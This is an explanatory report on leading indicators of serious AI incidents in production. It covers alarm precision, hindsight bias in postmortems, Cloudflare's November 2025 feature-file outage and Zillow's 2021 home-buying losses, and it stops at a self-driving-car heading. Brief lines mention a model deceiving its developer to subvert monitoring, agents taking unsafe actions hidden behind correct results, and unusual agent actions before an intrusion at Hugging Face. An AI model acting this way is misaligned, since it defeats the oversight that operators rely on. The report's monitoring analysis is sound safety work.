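# Leading Indicators Before Serious AI Incidents in Production Systems

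## What a leading indicator is and how to judge one

A leading indicator is a measurable signal that tends to change before something goes wrong and could warn of it. Doctors measure blood pressure for this reason, and airlines collect pilots' reports of close calls. In artificial intelligence, the idea applies to systems in production, which work on live data and produce outputs that affect people, other software or an organisation's decisions. An incident is an event in which such a system causes or contributes to harm or a large failure of service. Investigators often find that something had changed before an incident, such as a data file coming out malformed, forecast errors creeping up or users complaining.

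Developers test AI models before release, but those tests have limits. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) point out that a model can give different outputs for the same input, and that controlled tests leave out the variety of real use. Organisations therefore keep measuring after release, which they can do in two ways. Outcome monitoring means watching the harm or failure itself (injuries, losses, wrong answers, failed requests) to act quickly once it has begun. Precursor monitoring means watching leading indicators to act before harm occurs. However, these indicators also appear when no harm is about to occur, and accounts of past incidents seldom show how often.

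### Terms that are easy to confuse

A precursor is an event or condition that comes before an incident and contributes to it, such as a split rubber seal on a restaurant's refrigerator door. The reading on the refrigerator's thermometer is a leading indicator. People call both "warning signs", but either can be present without the other. A seal can leak for months in a kitchen that has no thermometer, and the temperature rises on any busy evening when the cooks keep opening the door, even if the seal is intact.

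Suppose the chicken spoils. If diners eat it and fall ill, that is an incident. If a cook smells it and throws it out, that is a near miss, an event that could have become an incident but caused little or no harm. The number of sick diners is an outcome indicator because it measures the harm itself, while the temperature is a leading indicator. Some signals can be both. One diner's complaint of stomach ache records a harm, and it may also be the earliest warning of an outbreak. The same is true of complaints about AI products, so whether a signal counts as leading depends on which harm one hopes to prevent.

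Specialists disagree on whether a near miss is an incident. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, written for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), reserve "AI incident" for actual harm and classify near misses as "AI hazards". *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) counts both harm and near misses as incidents, and notes that no consensus definition had emerged by July 2025. The law mostly follows the narrower definition; Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) compare the main texts in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*. Under the European Union's AI Act, the duty to report a "serious incident" begins with harm such as a death or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. California's law on frontier models, SB 53, is slightly broader. It also covers a model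 that deceives its developer to subvert monitoring, if this materially increases catastrophic risk, even if nobody has been harmed yet.

This report uses "incident" in the narrower sense, for an event that involves harm or a large failure of service. This excludes near misses, because counting them as incidents would make it impossible to test whether they tend to come before incidents.

The line between a near miss and a lesser event is also unclear. Atherton and McGregor's *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (2026), the rulebook for a public archive of AI incidents, accepts an event as "near harm" only if something outside the system prevented the damage. A robot that behaves dangerously until a worker cuts its power qualifies. A robot that detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down usually does not, because its built-in safeguard worked. This rule is sensible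 for an archive of harms, but anyone looking for warnings would want to know about both robots, since a safeguard that trips every week is itself a measurable signal. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) treats anomalies, recoveries and workarounds, along with near misses, as data about the health of a deployed system. Established high-risk industries routinely collect such data, but Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted equivalent for AI.

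Drift is a change over time in the data a model receives, or in how those data relate to what it predicts. A café that orders ice cream according to the weather forecast can experience both. An unusually hot June changes the incoming data by bringing temperatures outside the range in the café's records. If a rival opens across the road, the same warm day brings fewer customers, so a café using its old rule orders far too much, even though the temperatures may look ordinary. A check on incoming data would detect the unusual temperatures but not the change in how many customers a warm day brings.

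Drift of either kind can do damage without setting off the usual software alarms, which are triggered by slow responses and error messages. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026), a review of 94 academic and industry sources, describes systems that stay available and return technically valid responses while their predictions get worse. Drift can also be harmless. Whether a statistical change matters depends on what people do with the model's output, so monitoring the data alone cannot show whether it matters.

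An agent is an AI model that carries out a task in steps, using tools such as a command line or a browser. Each action it takes through a tool is a tool call. Naveed and colleagues observe that checking only an agent's final answer can miss loops, needless tool calls, or an unsafe action that led to a correct result. Similarly, someone who looks only at a birthday present cannot tell whether the person sent to buy it paid with a colleague's card.

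### Four measures of a warning signal

Four numbers describe how useful a signal is. Sensitivity is the share of incidents that the signal precedes. The false alarm rate is the share of incident-free periods in which the signal appears. Precision is the share of alarms followed by an incident. Lead time is the time between the first visible signal and the harm.

People confuse sensitivity and precision more than any other pair of measures. A car alarm may be very sensitive, going off at nearly every break-in, and still have poor precision because most of its alarms happen when nobody is breaking in.

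An invented example shows how much the two can differ. It covers 1,000 system-weeks, each being one AI system in use for one week. Five of these weeks come just before an incident. A signal appears in 4 of those 5 weeks and in 5% of the other 995, or about 50 weeks.

| Invented figures | Incident follows | No incident follows | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal appears | 4 | about 50 | about 54 |
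| Signal does not appear | 1 | about 945 | about 946 |
| Total | 5 | 995 | 1,000 |

The signal has a sensitivity of 80% and a false alarm rate of 5%. It raises about 54 alarms, and an incident follows 4 of them, so its precision is only about 7%, even though most people would call it a good signal based on the first two figures.

The cause is the rarity of incidents. If *p* is the share of weeks that precede an incident, *s* the sensitivity and *f* the false alarm rate, then

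precision = *s* × *p* / (*s* × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*)).

With *p* at 0.005, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first, so better sensitivity hardly helps. A signal that caught all five incidents would still have a precision of only 9%. Cutting the false alarm rate from 5% to 1% would raise precision to about 29%. If incidents were ten times rarer, all else equal, precision would drop below 1%. The most serious incidents are usually also the rarest, so precision tends to be lowest for the incidents where a warning would be most useful.

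A signal with a precision of 7% can still be useful, depending on the response it triggers. In the example, the chance of an incident in an average week is 0.5%, so the chance is about fifteen times higher after an alarm. If the response is a ten-minute look at a dashboard, 50 false alarms are worth accepting for four chances to prevent serious harm. If the response is to take a service offline, 50 false alarms may do more harm than the incidents would.

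Few figures of this kind have been published for AI systems in production. In the review by Naveed and colleagues, 78 sources present a monitoring approach or tool. Of these, 45 contain no formal evaluation, 24 report tests offline or under controlled conditions, and nine evaluate monitoring in live production. Evidence is also lacking on rules for when to escalate an AI incident to higher authorities. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) found no earlier work that had tested such rules on real incidents to see whether they catch the ones they should.

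*Agentic AI Governance and Lifecycle Management in Healthcare* (2026) reports a rare direct test of proposed indicators. It correlates two structural indicators with the incident rate one month later, in a baseline scenario without governance measures. The correlation was about 0.6 for a medium-sized organisation, a little over 0.4 for a small one, and about −0.47 for a large one. The suggested explanation for the negative result is a ceiling effect, in which incident rates levelled off while the indicators kept rising. A manager at the large organisation who relied on these indicators would have expected trouble at the wrong times. The test also does not yield a precision, because a correlation does not show how many false alarms a given threshold would set off.

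### When lead time is long enough

Lead time helps only if it exceeds the time that people or automatic safeguards need to notice the signal, decide what it means and act. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a signal appears 40 minutes before a service fails. The dashboard refreshes every 15 minutes, the engineer on duty needs 20 minutes to diagnose the problem, and restoring the previous version takes 30. The response can take 65 minutes in total, so the service fails before it is finished. Acting late may still limit the damage, but by then the signal is no more useful than good outcome monitoring.

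Each of the three steps can take far longer than a monitor's designers assume. Noticing is slow when no automatic check covers the problem. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which humans, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of production incidents. Deciding is slow when the signal is ambiguous or the person who sees it lacks the authority to stop anything. Acting can take minutes if the remedy is to restore an earlier version of a model, and months if a company has already bought something based on the model's predictions.

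Increasing lead time can also reduce precision. An operator can often get earlier warnings by lowering the alarm threshold, but more ordinary weeks then cross it too, causing more false alarms. People who have checked a dozen alarms and found nothing are likely to respond more slowly to the next one, which loses some of the time gained. Sidhu and colleagues expect it to become harder to balance sensitivity against the burden of frequent alerts as AI systems grow.

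### Why postmortems mislead

Most of what anyone knows about warning signs of AI incidents comes from postmortems, the written accounts that companies and investigators produce afterwards. In the table above, a postmortem author would see only the column of five weeks in which an incident followed, and could correctly report that the signal appeared in four of them. The author would not see the 50 weeks in which the same signal appeared and no incident followed, because nobody writes postmortems about those weeks.

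A collection of postmortems can therefore show how often a signal preceded harm, but not how often it appeared without harm. This means postmortems alone can't establish the signal's false alarm rate or precision, however honest and thorough they are. Statisticians call the general problem selection on the outcome. More postmortems don't solve it, because each one adds another case in which harm occurred. Calculating these measures also requires records of ordinary weeks, which few organisations publish.

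Hindsight bias, the tendency to see a past event as more predictable than it was, adds a psychological problem to the arithmetical one. In *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, a reprint of a 1975 paper, Fischhoff (2003) gave students short descriptions of unfamiliar events, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. Some students read no ending. Others read one of four possible endings, presented as the true one, though for most of them it was false. All then estimated how likely each ending had been, given the description. In all 24 comparisons, students who had read an ending rated it as more likely than students who had read none did, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

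In the same experiment, Fischhoff also asked how relevant each fact in the description was to the outcome. One fact was that British officers had learned caution only after sharp reverses. On a seven-point scale, it scored 5.78 among students who believed that the British had won, 4.11 among those who believed that the Gurkas had won, and 4.28 among those who had read no ending. Knowing the outcome had changed which facts looked important. Fischhoff quotes the historian Roberta Wohlstetter, who studied the missed warnings of the attack on Pearl Harbor: "After the event, of course, a signal is always crystal clear." Investigators who search old logs for signals also know the outcome.

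Trying to be fair does not seem to solve this. In another experiment, Fischhoff told students the ending and asked them to answer as if they did not know it. Their estimates for that ending were still higher than those of uninformed students in 13 of 16 comparisons, by 9.2 points on average.

Attempts to repeat these experiments have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists one success and two failures. The success, by Chen and colleagues in 2021, had 890 participants and found an effect of 0.60 standard deviations. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, repeated the "as if you did not know" experiment with 431 people in Brazil and found no significant difference, with a pooled effect of only 0.12. The two failures may not be independent, since both added the same question about depressive symptoms and report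 their null result in almost the same words. The size of the bias in this design remains uncertain. The case that the bias exists draws on a much broader literature, including work on medical diagnosis, court judgments and safety engineering, which Fischhoff surveys in *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025). According to that survey, warning people about the bias has no discernible effect, but helping them reconstruct what they could see at the time might reduce it.

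### How the seven cases were selected

The next sections cover seven cases: a faulty data file at the internet company Cloudflare, the home-price model of the property company Zillow, near misses and complaints involving self-driving cars, testers' unease about a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, user complaints about Anthropic's Claude, ChatGPT conversations that systems had flagged before deaths, and unusual actions by OpenAI's agents before an intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Each case has a documented timeline, which gives some protection against hindsight because dated log entries and messages show what somebody could have seen before anyone knew the outcome. The signals range from machine measurements to human misgivings, and the lead times range from minutes to months.

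All seven cases were included because something went wrong and somebody recorded it in detail, so they are no evidence that most incidents have visible signals, and still less that most signals lead to incidents. Public incident databases do not supply these frequencies either. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) and *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) both stress that a count of incidents means little without knowing how widely people use the systems and how readily they report trouble.

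Lead time can be measured from the times of the signal and the harm, without comparison to weeks without incidents. A single well-documented case can therefore show whether a warning was available for nine minutes or five months, and whether anyone who saw it could have acted.

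## Cloudflare, November 2025: a faulty data file for a bot-detection model

Cloudflare runs servers that sit between websites and their visitors, passing on pages and blocking attacks. On 18 November 2025, those servers began returning error pages for many of the sites they carry because a data file for a machine-learning model had grown too large for the software that loaded it. The fault lay in the data that Cloudflare's own systems supplied to the model, not in the model's predictions. It was not drift either, because no change in web traffic caused it.

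### What the file was for

Many requests to websites come from automated programs called bots. Some are welcome, such as search engine crawlers, while others try stolen passwords. Cloudflare's Bot Management product uses a model to score how likely each request is to be automated, and website owners write rules based on the score, such as blocking probable bots.

The model works from features, which are individual traits of a request. The feature file lists the features it should use, about 60 in November. According to Cloudflare's same-day postmortem (2025), the company's systems rebuilt this file every five minutes and sent it to the whole network. The updates were frequent because people who run malicious bots change their methods quickly, and a model with an old file would be slower to catch them.

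Each rebuild began with a query to a database cluster, a group of machines running one database system. The query requested the name and type of every column in a table of features, but did not specify which database the table was in. This had never mattered, because the query had returned columns from only one database. At 11:05 UTC, Cloudflare deployed a permissions change that made a second, underlying database visible. It contained the same columns, so the query began returning both sets, which gave the file many duplicate rows.

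The software on Cloudflare's servers reserved memory for at most 200 features, well above the 60 or so in use, but the new file exceeded that limit. The postmortem also says the file doubled in size, which would give only about 120 features, and does not explain the discrepancy. The code that loaded the file did not handle this error and stopped, so the server returned an error for any request that depended on the bot module.

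Some customers' traffic still went through an older version of the software, which kept running but gave every request a bot score of zero. As a result, website owners who blocked probable bots also blocked real visitors. The software had failed to produce proper scores, but to those owners it must have looked as if the model had gone badly wrong. A count of server errors would not have shown this failure.

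### Why the service kept recovering

Cloudflare was applying the permissions change to the database cluster gradually. Every five minutes, the query ran on some part of the cluster. It produced a bad file if the change had reached that part and a good file otherwise. Each file spread across the network within seconds, so the whole service could recover when a good file arrived and fail again five minutes later. Once the change had reached every machine, all the files were bad and the service stayed down.

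The postmortem dates the first failures to 11:20 in its text but 11:28 in its timeline. ThousandEyes (2025), a network-monitoring company, recorded them from about 11:30. One of Cloudflare's automated tests detected the problem at 11:31, and engineers began investigating a minute later.

Cloudflare's engineers suspected an attack because the system kept recovering every few minutes, which internal faults do not usually do. Then Cloudflare's public status page also went down. That page runs on infrastructure independent of Cloudflare's, so some engineers concluded that somebody might be attacking both, but the timing was a coincidence. Staff also worried in the incident chat that this was a continuation of a recent series of very large attacks from Aisuru, a network of hijacked devices.

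The most visible symptom also misled the team, which focused until 13:05 on Workers KV, a storage service that was failing only because it relied on the broken software. A workaround then reduced the damage, and by 13:37 engineers were working to restore an earlier version of the feature file. They stopped the production of new files at 14:24, and most traffic was flowing normally by 14:30. The last services recovered at 17:06.

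Noticing the failure therefore took 11 minutes at most, working out the cause took about two hours, and fixing it took a little under one. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), the recovery plan that the company published in December, adds that its own security systems kept staff from tools they needed for the repair. (The plan puts the significant failures at about two hours and ten minutes, although the times in the postmortem span more than three.)

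The timing of the failures was a clue to their cause. The service could switch between working and failing only when a new file arrived, so the switches should have followed the file's five-minute schedule. Engineers might have found the file sooner by comparing the error graph with a list of scheduled jobs, though this is much easier to see in hindsight.

### Which signals existed, and for how long

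| Signal | First visible | What checked it | Lead time before the first errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in database permissions | 11:05 | Staff had planned the change, but the query still relied on seeing a single database | 15 or 23 minutes |
| Duplicate rows and a higher row count | When the first bad file appeared; exact time unpublished | The postmortem mentions no check before distribution; servers applied the limit of 200 as they loaded the file | Probably seconds |
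| Larger file size | Same moment | As for the row count | Probably seconds |
| Intermittent server errors | 11:20 or 11:28 | An automated test, at 11:31 | None |

The permissions change was the earliest warning sign, and it was a precursor because it helped cause the outage. It would have made a poor alarm, though, because large companies change database permissions all the time and almost all of those changes are harmless.

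The row count was a far better signal, but its lead time was much shorter. No engineer can read an alert, understand it and intervene within seconds, but an automatic check can block the file if it runs between the step that makes the file and the step that sends it out. The lead time then hardly matters, because the file is not sent until the check is finished.

Cloudflare limited the number of features to 200, but the check ran only after the file had reached the servers, and exceeding the limit stopped the software.

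### Would a simple check have prevented the outage?

One rule could have rejected any file that listed the same feature twice, and another any file with more than 200 features. Either would almost certainly have caught the bad files on 18 November. Both would also have had a false alarm rate close to zero, because such files should never exist. A file with 201 features would have crashed the software whatever the reason for the extra rows, so rejecting it could not have been a mistake.

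Servers that reject a faulty file still need something to work with, and Cloudflare's could have kept using the previous file. *Code Orange* identifies two places where better handling of the failure would probably have protected customers. The software that read the file could have fallen back on safe defaults, at worst losing some of the model's latest fine-tuning. Failing that, the core software could have let traffic through when the bot module broke. Some bots would have got past, but for most websites that is a smaller problem than being offline.

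It is hard to know beforehand which check to write, even though the right one for this file is obvious now. In October, an engineer would have had to pick this file out from all those that Cloudflare's systems pass to one another, and imagine this particular way of breaking it. Engineers also had less reason to be suspicious of the file because it came from inside the company. To address this, Cloudflare's first remedy in the November postmortem was to treat the configuration files it generates as warily as input from users.

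### What checks on data cost

Fixed rules catch only the errors that somebody has thought of. To catch others, engineers compare new data with past data and flag anything unusual. False alarms then become a problem, because data often change for good reasons.

*Moving Fast With Broken Data*, a 2023 paper about a data validation system at Meta, explains the dilemma. Meta frequently retrains its models on new data, and almost every batch contains some corrupted features. Blocking every imperfect batch would leave old models in service, but blocking too few would let broken models into service. The system therefore has to determine whether a batch is corrupted enough to matter, which is harder than checking a list for duplicates. In a case study with Instagram's data, Meta's new method had on average 2.1 times the precision of the baseline. Since precision cannot exceed 100%, more than half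 of the baseline's alarms must have been false in at least some of the comparisons.

Published figures for such methods can also look better than the results would be in daily use. *Auto-Validate by-History* (2023) describes a way to derive checks automatically from a data pipeline's earlier runs, and reports a test on 2,000 columns of data over 60 successive runs. In 60,000 trials, the method checked real data from the next run, and researchers counted any alarm as probably false because the vast majority of production data are fine. In another 40,000, they substituted altered data to see whether the method caught faults. Faults were therefore far more common than in any working pipeline, and the same method would have a lower precision where faults are rare, as the formula in the previous section implies.

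Cloudflare's system generated a new file every five minutes, or 288 times a day. Suppose a statistical check wrongly flagged 1% of good files, a hypothetical but respectable rate. It would raise about three false alarms a day, or roughly a thousand a year, to catch a fault that might occur once in several years. The team would soon switch the check off if every alarm woke an engineer, but hardly anyone would notice if an alarm only made the servers keep the old file for another five minutes. However, if the check wrongly rejected every new file for a week, the model would be a week out of date. A sensible design would therefore call an engineer only after several rejections in a row.

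### The remedies and the outages that followed

Besides stricter handling of its own files, Cloudflare promised in November to add more switches for turning features off across the network, to review how its core software behaves when something fails, and to stop error reports from overloading its machines. (During the outage, the debugging systems had used so much processing power that they slowed responses further.)

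The December plan went further by extending Cloudflare's staged software releases to configuration changes, including the feature file. Cloudflare already released new software first to its own employees' traffic and then to a growing share of customers, and automatically restored the old version if errors rose. Configuration changes skipped these stages and reached the whole network in seconds. Under this plan, an error on the first few servers is an outcome indicator for the customers who use those servers and a leading indicator for everyone else. Staged release doesn't require predicting what will go wrong, but some customers are still harmed first. Strict error thresholds can also stop good releases, and *Code Orange* says Cloudflare will tolerate such false alarms for some services.

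The second outage came before this work was finished. According to Cloudflare's same-day report (2025), engineers were gradually introducing a change on 5 December to protect customers from a newly disclosed vulnerability. An internal testing tool could not handle the change, so they turned the tool off. This seemed harmless, but they did it through the system that updates every server at once, and it triggered a bug that had been in the code for years. Websites accounting for about 28% of Cloudflare's HTTP traffic failed for about 25 minutes. Automated alerts led Cloudflare to declare an incident within three minutes. Checking data files would not have helped, because the instruction was valid and the fault was in the code that carried it out. A staged release probably would have limited the damage. Cloudflare had known this for more than two weeks, but as Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes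 on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025) observes, addressing known risks takes time.

On 20 February 2026, the remedies contributed to an outage. *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* (Tuber and Trumic, 2026) describes a new automatic task meant to replace a risky manual one. The task was supposed to find and delete blocks of internet addresses that customers had asked Cloudflare to remove. Because of a bug, its query returned all the customers' address blocks, and the task began deleting them. It had withdrawn about 1,100 of 4,306 blocks when an engineer stopped it, 50 minutes after the withdrawals began. The rest survived because the task worked through the blocks one after another.

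This failure closely resembles the one in November: a query returned far more rows than it should have, and a program acted on the result even though the number was implausible. The row count was again a leading indicator, and again no check used it in time. Tuber and Trumic promise a mechanism that halts changes that spread too fast or too widely. It would only need to detect that something was deleting addresses at an abnormal rate, without recognising this particular bug.

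By May 2026, Cloudflare had completed the programme. Most configuration changes now go out in stages. If the bot-detection software receives a file it cannot read, it keeps using the previous one or, if there is none, lets traffic through. A new internal rule requires every service to check that the systems supplying it are in an expected state, and AI code reviewers flag code that breaks such rules. Cloudflare expects that it would now detect the November fault after only a small percentage of traffic had been affected. The December and February outages do not test that prediction, because both occurred before the work was complete.

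A file that loads properly but has the wrong contents is harder to stop. If the duplicates had brought the November file to 120 rows instead of more than 200, it would have stayed under the limit and the servers would have accepted it. Only a check of the rows or of the model's resulting scores could have exposed the mistake.

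## Zillow, 2021: a home-price model and a changing market

In 2021, the property company Zillow bought thousands of homes for more than it could resell them for. Its software kept running during the purchases, and most of the losses became visible only months later, whereas Cloudflare's servers began failing within minutes of receiving a bad file.

### How Zillow Offers worked and why it closed

Zillow's best-known product is the Zestimate, an automatic estimate of a home's current value. In April 2018, the company also began buying homes. Under its Zillow Offers programme, owners could request a cash offer and sell within as little as a week, and Zillow would then repair and resell the home. Zillow meant to earn money from fees, not rising prices, and aimed to keep its profit or loss on each resale within 2%. With such thin margins, it needed high volume, and chief executive Rich Barton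 set a target of 5,000 homes a month.

The *Corrected Consolidated Class Action Complaint* (2022), from a lawsuit by Zillow's shareholders, gives the most detailed public description of how Zillow priced homes. An offer usually started with the Zestimate, which pricing analysts then adjusted. Other models estimated how long the home would take to sell and how its value would change in that time. Zillow offered the price it expected to resell the home for, minus the cost of repairs. Barton later told investors that the business depended on predicting prices three to six months ahead.

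On 2 November 2021, Zillow (2021) announced that it would close the programme. It wrote down the value of its homes by about $304 million for the third quarter, because it had paid more for them than it now expected to sell them for. It forecast another $240 million to $265 million of losses in the fourth quarter, mainly on homes it had yet to buy. It also planned to cut about a quarter of its staff, or between 1,600 and 2,000 jobs, depending on whether the workforce was just over 6,400 (Michigan Public, 2021) or roughly 8,000 (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2021).

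Barton said the reason was that home prices had proved far harder to forecast than the company had expected. The shareholder letter, quoted in ZDNet's *Zillow says difficulty of forecasting, huge capital need felled home buying business*, gave a second reason: the business would make steady profits only at a scale that required too much capital. Management also blamed shortages of labour and supplies, which had delayed repairs.

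### How a forecast turns into a loss

In a hypothetical example that ignores fees and repairs, a home is worth $400,000 today. The model forecasts that prices will keep rising by 1.5% a month, which would make the home worth about $424,000 in four months. The company offers that amount. Then price growth slows to 0.5% a month, and the home sells for about $408,000. The company loses $16,000, even though prices never fell. This is drift, because the same facts about the house now predict a lower resale price.

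Sellers' choices make the loss larger. Owners know about problems the company may miss, such as a damp cellar or a noisy neighbour, and can compare its offer with what they could get elsewhere. They are therefore more likely to accept an offer that is too high than one that is too low, which economists call adverse selection. Suppose 300 owners receive offers. In a steady market, a third of the offers are $20,000 too low, a third are exactly right and a third are $20,000 too high. In a slower market, each of the same offers is $16,000 higher relative to what the home will sell for.

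| Invented figures | Accepted in a steady market | Accepted in a slower market |
|---|---|---|
| 100 lowest offers | 10 (each $20,000 too low) | 25 (each $4,000 too low) |
| 100 middle offers | 30 (correct) | 50 (each $16,000 too high) |
| 100 highest offers | 60 (each $20,000 too high) | 75 (each $36,000 too high) |
| Homes bought | 100 | 150 |
| Average overpayment | $10,000 | About $22,700 |

In the steady market, the offers are right on average, but the company still overpays by $10,000 a home. A 3% fee would cover that, but it would not cover the overpayment in the slower market, where the company also buys 50% more homes. Total overpayment rises from $1 million to $3.4 million. The company can see the jump in acceptances immediately, four months before the losses appear.

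One of Zillow's checks could have missed this problem. In February 2021, its chief analytics officer, Stan Humphries, said that when owners declined an offer and sold elsewhere, the price differed from Zillow's offer by less than 1%. This comparison covered only homes Zillow did not buy. In the steady-market column above, the homes of owners who decline sell for an average of $5,000 (about 1.2%) more than the offer, while the company overpays by $10,000 on the homes it buys.

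### The signals and their dates

Zillow's reports to investors contain the figures for resale profits, acceptances and inventory. The staff concerns come from the complaint, which draws on five unnamed former employees and on articles in the Wall Street Journal, Bloomberg and Business Insider. These concerns are allegations that have not been tested at trial.

| Signal | When it was visible | How people interpreted it | Time before closure |
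|---|---|---|---|
| Resale profits far outside the 2% band | February 2021 | A strong market, and offers that were too low | Almost nine months |
| Staff concerns about overpaying (alleged) | April or May | Managers said it was part of the plan | About six months |
| More owners accepting offers | Second quarter; public on 5 August | Better pricing models | At least three months |
| Unsold homes more than doubling | End of June; public on 5 August | Growth | About four months |
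| Price cuts on Zillow's homes in Phoenix | 4 October | Outside analysts suspected overpayment | Four weeks |

The earliest warning sign was unexpectedly high profits. Before interest, Zillow made 6.7% on homes it resold in the last quarter of 2020 and 5.5% in the first quarter of 2021, because prices had risen faster than its models predicted. According to a former data scientist, management concluded that its offers were too low to win enough sellers. The profits were evidence of drift, but someone watching only for losses would have missed it. An unexpectedly large profit is also a forecast error, and it should have made Zillow less confident in its next forecast, whether the market rose or fell.

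The rise in acceptances was also ambiguous. The data scientist says a dashboard, updated daily, showed executives how many offers Zillow had made and how many owners had accepted. In August, the company publicly celebrated "rapid gains" in the share of requests that led to signed agreements, and credited its improved models. Better models would have raised acceptances if earlier offers had been too low, but overpaying would have raised them too. The acceptance rate alone could not show which had happened, and managers had good reason to welcome the increase because they had a target for purchases.

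Unsold inventory was more informative when compared with sales. Zillow held 1,422 homes at the end of March, fewer than it had sold in the previous three months. By the end of June it held 3,142, about one and a half times its quarterly sales. RISMedia (2021) reported an inventory of around 9,800 at the closure, more than three times third-quarter sales of 3,032, or over nine months of sales at that pace. A growing company holds more homes, but growth alone should not have quadrupled the ratio of inventory to sales.

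Some of the homes were waiting for repairs. A former field manager says his market in the south-eastern United States had about 700 homes awaiting work in June and 1,000 in September, compared with about 300 normally under renovation. Former employees allege that Zillow had cut contractors' pay and that contractors then refused jobs. Each week of waiting pushed the resale further past the period covered by the model's price forecast.

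One pricing analyst says that he and his colleagues also complained on Slack about software that was raising the prices they set, and that the machine-learning team insisted the software was working correctly. He also reviewed homes that hadn't sold after 60 or 90 days and concluded every time that they would have sold at his original price. He was not impartial, since Zillow assessed him on the accuracy of his valuations, but he based his judgment on actual unsold homes.

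Another former manager recalls that in July or August Barton mentioned possibly slowing or stopping purchases to clear the backlog. Zillow did not stop signing new contracts until mid-October. It bought 9,680 homes in the third quarter and, because it had already agreed to, 8,594 more in the fourth. For each home, the useful lead time therefore ended when Zillow signed the contract, months before it announced the losses. Acting on a warning at the end of June could have prevented many of these purchases, but the analysts' warning in October came too late for almost all of them.

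### Label delay

In machine learning, a label is the true answer used to check a prediction. For Zillow's forecasts, it was the price at which a home eventually sold. Label delay is the time between a prediction and its label. A spam filter's users may correct it within minutes, but a forecast made in June for a home that sells in October has a label delay of four months. With a delay this long, outcome monitoring is always late, because the company keeps making decisions while it waits for the results of earlier ones.

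Zillow's report of 5 August shows that the latest results can be misleading. Homes resold in the second quarter had made a 5.8% profit, again well above the 2% band. Zillow had probably bought most of them before it sharply raised its offers, so the figure reflected its earlier buying. Meanwhile, it was buying homes on which it would later expect to lose money.

The first sale prices available can also be unrepresentative. Well-priced homes tend to sell quickly, while overpriced ones stay on the market and have no sale price yet. An average of completed sales therefore makes recent purchases look better than they are. Analysts can correct for this by following all the homes bought in a given month and counting how many remain unsold after 60 or 90 days.

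Another way to reduce the delay is to use a substitute for the label that arrives sooner. Zillow could have watched its asking prices and price cuts, as outsiders did with later and less detailed information. On 4 October, analysts at RBC Capital Markets inferred from price cuts in Phoenix that Zillow had paid too much for many homes. KeyBanc's analysis, which the press reported on 1 November, found that Zillow had priced 66% of its homes below what it paid for them, by an average of 4.5%.

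Even an asking price is available only after the repairs. Zillow could have checked its offers sooner by comparing them each week with that week's sales of similar homes nearby, although those sales would not have shown how prices would move over the next few months. Drift detectors (discussed in a later section) can work without labels, but those that check only incoming data could miss such a change in prices, as in the café example.

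### Did the model fail, or did managers override it?

Zillow said publicly that the market had outrun its forecasts. The investors blame managers, alleging that Zillow fell behind its purchase targets in early 2021 and responded with Project Ketchup, a pun on catching up with its rival Opendoor. Under the project, software raised offers above the figure that the model and the analysts had produced. The data scientist recalls additions averaging 7% to 8% by July. The pricing analyst says they started at around $10,000 and reached as much as $100,000 on one home. By his account, they applied to about 10% of offers at first and 90% by September.

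Zillow's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026), which asked the US Supreme Court to hear its appeal, repeats that the company could not predict prices accurately enough and describes the disputed changes as "manual adjustments" to improve the algorithms' accuracy. Each side had an interest in its version, because a bad forecast is not fraud and the investors needed to show that executives had concealed something.

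The two explanations imply different warning signals. If the market changed faster than the model could adapt, the most important signals were forecast error and early proxies for it, such as price cuts. Zillow would have needed to detect the drift quickly and buy fewer homes while its forecasts were unreliable.

If managers caused the overpayment, the best signal was the amount they added to the model's prices. Zillow could have calculated this on the day of each offer, without waiting for the home to sell. Going by the data scientist's recollection, a rule that alerted senior managers when the average addition exceeded 2% would have gone off by about June. Checking the model's forecasts against sale prices might have shown nothing wrong, because Zillow wasn't paying the prices the model produced. The analysts' complaints would also have been valuable, because analysts could see both the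 model's price and the price Zillow paid.

However, the roles of the model and the managers may not be so distinct. The pricing analyst believed, though he could not say exactly why, that the additions reflected where the machine-learning team expected prices to be in 60 to 90 days. If so, the additions were themselves partly forecasts. The data scientist recalls managers saying that they wanted to keep up with a hot market, but also that they were willing to take more risk.

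A rough calculation suggests that the additions caused much of Zillow's swing from profit to loss. In November, Barton said that Zillow expected to lose 5% to 7% on the homes it held, whereas it had made a 5.8% profit on second-quarter resales. The difference is about 11 to 13 percentage points. Additions of 7% to 8% would account for between half and three-quarters of it, and the market, repair delays and other causes would account for the rest. This assumes that both figures measure profit in the same way, and it relies on one unnamed person's memory of the additions.

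The most likely explanation combines the two. The model lagged behind rising prices in the spring, managers overcorrected, and the additions stayed in place after the forecasts behind them became too optimistic. A manual correction for drift can go out of date just as a model can, so it needs the same monitoring.

No court has decided between the accounts. In December 2022, the judge allowed most of the investors' claims to proceed (Zilly, 2022, *Barua v. Zillow Group Inc et al*). After the Supreme Court declined to hear its appeal, Zillow agreed in October 2026 to pay $212.5 million without admitting wrongdoing (Stempel, 2026, *Zillow to pay $212.5 million to settle class action over failed real estate venture*). If a judge approves the settlement, there will be no trial to bring out the evidence that could resolve the dispute: the model's figure for each home, the amount added to it and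 the final sale price.

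## Self-driving cars: near misses and complaints before harm

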